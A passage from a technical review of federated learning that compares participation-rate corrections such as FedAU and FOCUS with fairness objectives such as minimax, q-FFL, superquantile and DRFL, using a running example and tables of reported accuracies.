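2. When it takes part again, it records the count as an interval and restarts from zero.
3. If the count reaches a limit K first, the client records K and restarts.
4. Its weight is the average of its recorded intervals. It multiplies its update by this weight before sending it.

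With K = 50, a client that takes part in rounds 20 and 50 and then stays away for 100 rounds has recorded intervals of 20, 30, 50 and 50 rounds, so its weight is their average, 37.5. The server doesn't need access to the weight, so the method works with secure aggregation.

The limit K prevents one long absence early in training from producing a huge weight, but it also gives the rarest clients too little weight. A client that takes part in 2% of rounds should have a weight of 50 but gets about 32, and one that takes part in 0.1% of rounds should have 1,000 but gets about 49. If the minority clients in the running example took part in only 0.1% of rounds, w would settle near 0.005 instead of 0.1. Wang and Ji prove that the error vanishes if K grows slowly with the length of training, but a larger K makes the weights noisier.

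They tested FedAU with 250 clients, strong label skew (α = 0.1) and participation rates that depended on the classes a client held. No client's rate was below 2%. Test accuracy with independent participation, over five random seeds, was as follows:

| Rule | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.2% ± 0.3 | 74.1% ± 0.8 | 48.8% ± 0.7 | 56.6% ± 2.0 |
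| Division by the true rates | 88.4% ± 0.5 | 77.0% ± 0.5 | 50.6% ± 0.4 | 60.5% ± 0.5 |
| FedAU, no limit | 89.3% ± 0.5 | 77.1% ± 0.4 | 52.3% ± 0.4 | 61.5% ± 0.4 |
| FedAU, K = 50 | 89.6% ± 0.4 | 77.3% ± 0.3 | 52.1% ± 0.6 | 62.7% ± 0.2 |

FedAU gained 2.4 to 6.1 points over plain averaging. It even did slightly better than dividing by the true rates, which Wang and Ji attribute to the difference between a client's actual participation and its probability. Over 10,000 rounds, a client with a 2% chance takes part about 200 times, give or take 28, so the weight that fits its actual participation can be anywhere from 44 to 58. When they allowed rates below 2%, a limit of 500 or more damaged accuracy badly, but K = 50 did not. Participation was tied to class, so the gains probably come from classes that seldom appeared, but the tables give only averages over all classes.

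### Exact convergence without knowing the rates

*Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* presents FOCUS, an algorithm in which the server keeps a running total of the clients' gradients instead of estimating rates.

1. A participating client downloads the model and trains on it.
2. It sends the difference between its latest gradient and the one it reported last time.
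3. The server adds the difference to the total and moves the model in the direction that the total indicates.

The total therefore always contains the most recent gradient of every client that has ever taken part, whether or not it is taking part in the current round. With strongly convex losses, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round at a fixed step size, while FedAvg and FedAU do not reach the optimum unless the step size shrinks towards zero. For general non-convex losses, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, which is faster than the typical 1/√T.

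The proof assumes smooth losses and a nonzero chance of participation for every client. It does not cover participation that depends on the previous round, and the main theorem uses exact gradients rather than small-batch estimates. The permitted step size shrinks in proportion to the rarest client's participation share raised to the power 1.5. If that share falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 1,000, so a very rare minority client could make exact convergence extremely slow. The main test was a ridge regression with 16 clients. FOCUS reached the optimum, as did SCAFFOLD, an older method that also corrects for client drift, but FedAvg and FedAU did not.

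Storing old gradients helps represent clients that stop taking part. Suppose the ten minority clients in the running example each take part once, when w = 0, and never return. Each still contributes its stored slope of −1 to the total, while the 90 majority clients keep theirs up to date, so w settles where 90w − 10 = 0, at 0.111. This is close to the correct value of 0.1 only because a minority client's slope hardly changes between w = 0 and w = 0.1. In a neural network, old gradients can be misleading. Wang and Ji also tested MIFA, which stores every client's last update. On CIFAR-10 it matched FedAU when clients took part independently, but when they were available in cycles it scored 70.6%, below FedAU (76.6%) and even plain averaging (73.3%).

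### Minimising the worst loss

All these corrections aim at the data-weighted objective. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, questioned that target. A server cannot know whether the people who will use the model resemble the pooled training data, so they proposed training for the worst possible mixture of clients:

minimise over w: max Σ λ_k F_k(w), with the maximum taken over all weights λ_k ≥ 0 that add up to 1

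The maximum weighted loss is always the loss of the client with the highest loss. During training, the server repeatedly updates the model to lower the weighted loss, then raises each client's weight in proportion to its loss and rescales the weights to add up to one.

Mohri and colleagues show with a small example that training on the average can serve one client poorly even with unlimited data. One client's label is always 1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal chances. A model trained on an equal mix of their data gives 1 a probability of 75%, which leaves the second client with a loss of 0.84. A probability of 50% would give both clients a loss of 0.69.

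In the running example, the minimax solution is w = 0.5, which selection by highest loss also reaches. The ten minority clients then hold half of the total weight.

### Softer objectives

Li and colleagues made the degree of protection adjustable with q-FFL (q-fair federated learning):

f_q(w) = Σ [p_k / (q + 1)] F_k(w)^(q+1)

The gradient of the q-FFL objective is Σ p_k F_k(w)^q ∇F_k(w), where F_k is client k's loss and p_k is its weight. Each client's contribution is therefore multiplied by its loss to the power q. With q = 0, this is the ordinary objective. As q grows, the client with the highest loss dominates and the solution approaches minimax. Changing q also changes the appropriate step size, which the q-FedAvg algorithm calculates from the one tuned for q = 0.

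Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2020), in *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, minimised the superquantile, the average loss over the worst-served fraction θ of clients. This is the same as a minimax objective in which no client's weight may exceed p_k/θ. In each round the server sends the model to a random set of devices, collects their losses, and trains only on the devices whose loss is above a threshold. With θ = 0.5 and ten similar devices, about five train. The procedure resembles power-of-choice, but the server draws the candidates uniformly and weights the results by dataset size. Laguel and colleagues proved convergence only for an idealised version in which every device takes part. Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*, proved convergence rates for a stochastic algorithm with client filtering.

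The running example shows how the objectives compare when every client takes part:

| Objective | Final w | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-weighted | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| q-FFL, q = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.371 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Superquantile, worst half | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.32 | 0.228 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 0.45 | 0.151 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
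| Minimax, or superquantile of the worst fifth | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

For q = 1, the solution satisfies 0.9w³ = 0.1(1 − w)³. Small departures from the data-weighted objective raise the average loss relatively little. Minimizing the superquantile of the worst half cuts the minority's loss by 21% and raises the average by 11%, whereas minimax cuts the minority's loss by 69% and nearly triples the average.

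No formula determines which row is right. Laguel and colleagues propose training several models with different values of θ and letting each user choose, because privacy rules prevent the server from measuring how unusual a user is. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that each device could use its own validation data to pick the best of several models.

### Weights that follow the loss

In *A Dynamic Reweighting Strategy for Fair Federated Learning*, Zhao and Joshi objected that q-FFL is hard to tune because its best q ranged from 0.001 to 5 across datasets. Their objective, DRFL, leaves the local loss unchanged and gives client k a weight proportional to p_k F_k^(q+1), using the loss from the previous model. The default, q = 0, makes the weight proportional to the loss, and q = −1 gives FedAvg. DRFL with a given q moves the model in the same direction as q-FFL with q + 1, so its default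 would lead to w = 0.32 in the running example if every client took part.

Zhao and Joshi combined these weights with power-of-choice and polled every client when the federation was small. Much of the effect then comes from the selection. With three places per round and all 100 clients polled, minority clients would fill every place until w reached about 0.5, and the new weights would change little. The tests did not separate the effect of selection from that of the weights.

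### Average and worst-client results

The table compares each method's results with those of ordinary training in the same paper. The worst-served group is the lowest-scoring tenth of devices for q-FFL, and either the group named in the first column or the worst class for the other methods.

| Method and data | Average, ordinary | Average, new | Worst-served, ordinary | Worst-served, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
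| Agnostic, Adult census (doctorate holders) | 82.1% | 80.1% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Agnostic, Fashion-MNIST (shirts) | 81.8% | 82.3% | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| q-FFL, synthetic data, q = 1 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| q-FFL, vehicle sensors, q = 5 | 87.3% | 87.7% | 43.0% | 69.9% |
| q-FFL, sentiment of tweets, q = 1 | 65.1% | 66.5% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| q-FFL, Shakespeare, q = 0.001 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 39.7% | 42.1% |
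| DRFL, Adult census (doctorate holders) | 83.1% | 83.1% | 65.6% | 75.9% |
| DRFL, Fashion-MNIST (worst of three classes) | 77.7% | 81.4% | 70.7% | 79.1% |

The worst-served group gained accuracy in every row. The gain was largest on the vehicle data, where q-FFL raised accuracy for the worst tenth of clients by 27 points and lowered it for the best tenth by less than two. The shirt results are less certain, because accuracy varied between runs by 6 to 8 points in Mohri and colleagues' experiment.

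Zhao and Joshi's census test comes closest to the case of a single minority client. One of 30 clients held all the records of people with doctorates, and DRFL raised accuracy for that client by ten percentage points without lowering the average. q-FFL did equally well, with 75.7% accuracy there. Doctorate holders are a minority in these data but generally not a disadvantaged group.

Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with the agnostic objective, with all devices taking part in every round. For doctorate holders, accuracy was 69.9% with ordinary training, 73.0% ± 2.2 with the agnostic objective and 74.4% ± 0.9 with q-FFL. For shirts, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 71.4% ± 4.2 and 74.7% ± 0.9. The agnostic method is designed to minimise the worst loss, so q-FFL's lead probably comes from easier optimisation. The minimax objective is not smooth at points where the worst-served client changes.

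### Sampling for minimax training

Minimax training concentrates weight on a few clients, and those clients may have slow connections. Xu, Liang and colleagues, in *Client Sampling for Communication-Efficient Distributed Minimax Optimization*, combined the minimax objective with inverse-probability weighting to deal with this. In each round, their algorithm chooses the probabilities r_k that minimise

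Σ λ_k / r_k + c Σ r_k T_k

where T_k is client k's upload time and c sets the price of time. The server divides each gradient it receives by r_k. It then asks a uniformly random set of clients for their losses, a single number each, and updates the weights λ_k.

Without the time term, r_k is proportional to √λ_k. At the minimax solution of the running example, a minority client has nine times the weight of a majority client, so the server would sample it three times as often and count each of its updates three times as much. The server samples a slow client with a lower probability, though never zero, and gives each of its updates correspondingly more weight.

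Xu and colleagues simulated ten clients with one class each, and half of the clients took ten times as long to upload as the others. On Fashion-MNIST, their method trained a simple linear classifier to 55% accuracy for its worst client after 443 seconds of communication. Minimax training needed 666 seconds with uniform sampling and 873 seconds with every client in every round. Ordinary training did not reach 55% within 1,000 seconds. The method's average accuracy was about as good as that of the best alternative. But all ten clients were equally rare, so the test could not show whether the method sacrifices accuracy for a majority.

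### Noise, overfitting and lost accuracy

Objectives that favour high losses have the same weakness as selection by loss, because a client with wrong labels looks badly served. Suppose 20 of the 90 majority clients in the running example have mislabelled data that add 1 to each client's loss at every w.

| Objective | Minority loss, all labels correct | Minority loss, 20 mislabelled clients |
|---|---|---|
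| Data-weighted | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Superquantile, worst half | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.228 | 0.363 |
| Minimax | 0.125 | 0.500 |

Minimax now minimizes only the loss of the mislabelled clients, which is lowest at w = 0, and serves the minority worse than ordinary training does. The superquantile of the worst half is unaffected because the worst half includes both groups. None of the papers on these objectives tested them with mislabelled clients. The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' comparison, in which a method that favours high-loss clients still slightly beat FedAvg when 40% of clients had many wrong labels.

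A model can overfit to small clients even when their labels are correct. In the learning guarantee of Mohri and colleagues, the sampling error for a client that carries all the weight is proportional to 1/√n_k, so it is ten times as large with 100 examples as with 10,000. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that this makes the guarantee loose for phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues recommend treating clusters of them as the units, but a cluster's average can hide a lone minority client. Li and colleagues found that giving every device equal weight tended to produce more even accuracy than q-FFL on the training data, but less even accuracy on the test data. They suggest that equal weighting overfits to devices with very few examples, whereas q-FFL lowers a device's weight once its loss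 is small.

Average accuracy fell by at most two points in the experiments in the table above, and sometimes rose. The result was less favourable for a language model that Mohri and colleagues trained on conversations and documents. The agnostic objective improved perplexity on documents, the worse-served kind, from 97.0 to 86.3, but worsened it on conversations from 62.5 to 78.5 and overall from 68.2 to 80.0. A single model of fixed size had to share its capacity between two kinds of text, much as w is pulled between two optima in the running example.

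Finally, badly served clients' losses count only if those clients take part. If minority clients took part half as often as the others in the running example, q-FFL with q = 1 would leave them with a loss of 0.262 instead of 0.228, and if they never took part, every objective here would end at w = 0. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that q-FedAvg's advantage shrank under realistic phone availability. A server can both divide by the participation rate and give high losses more weight, as Xu and colleagues' algorithm shows.

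### Personalised models

The trade-offs in the running example exist because all clients must share one value of w. Personalisation lets each client adapt the shared model instead. If every client starts from w = 0.1 and takes ten local steps, each closing a tenth of the remaining distance to its own optimum, the minority's loss falls from 0.405 to 0.049 and the majority's from 0.005 to 0.0006. Mukhtiar and colleagues list personalisation among the main routes to even performance because clients may have different learning goals.

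The evidence on badly served clients is limited. Li and colleagues applied their objective, q-FFL, to meta-learning, which trains a starting model that adapts quickly to new tasks. They tested it on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, using five training steps to adapt the model to each task. Without q-FFL, accuracy averaged 79.1%, but ranged from 61.2% ± 3.2 on the worst tenth of tasks to 94.0% on the best tenth, so personalised models can still perform very unevenly. Adding q-FFL with q = 0.1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 62.5% ± 5.3, which is well within the variation between runs. They did not report accuracy before adaptation, so the experiment does not show how much personalisation helped.

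Personalisation also suits some minority clients better than others. It works when the same input needs different answers at different clients and the client has enough labelled examples to learn its own. If only one clinic treats a rare disease, it could adapt the model to its patients, but a hospital seeing its first such patient has no examples to adapt with. That hospital relies on what the shared model learned from the clinic, which depends on how often the clinic took part and how much weight its updates received.
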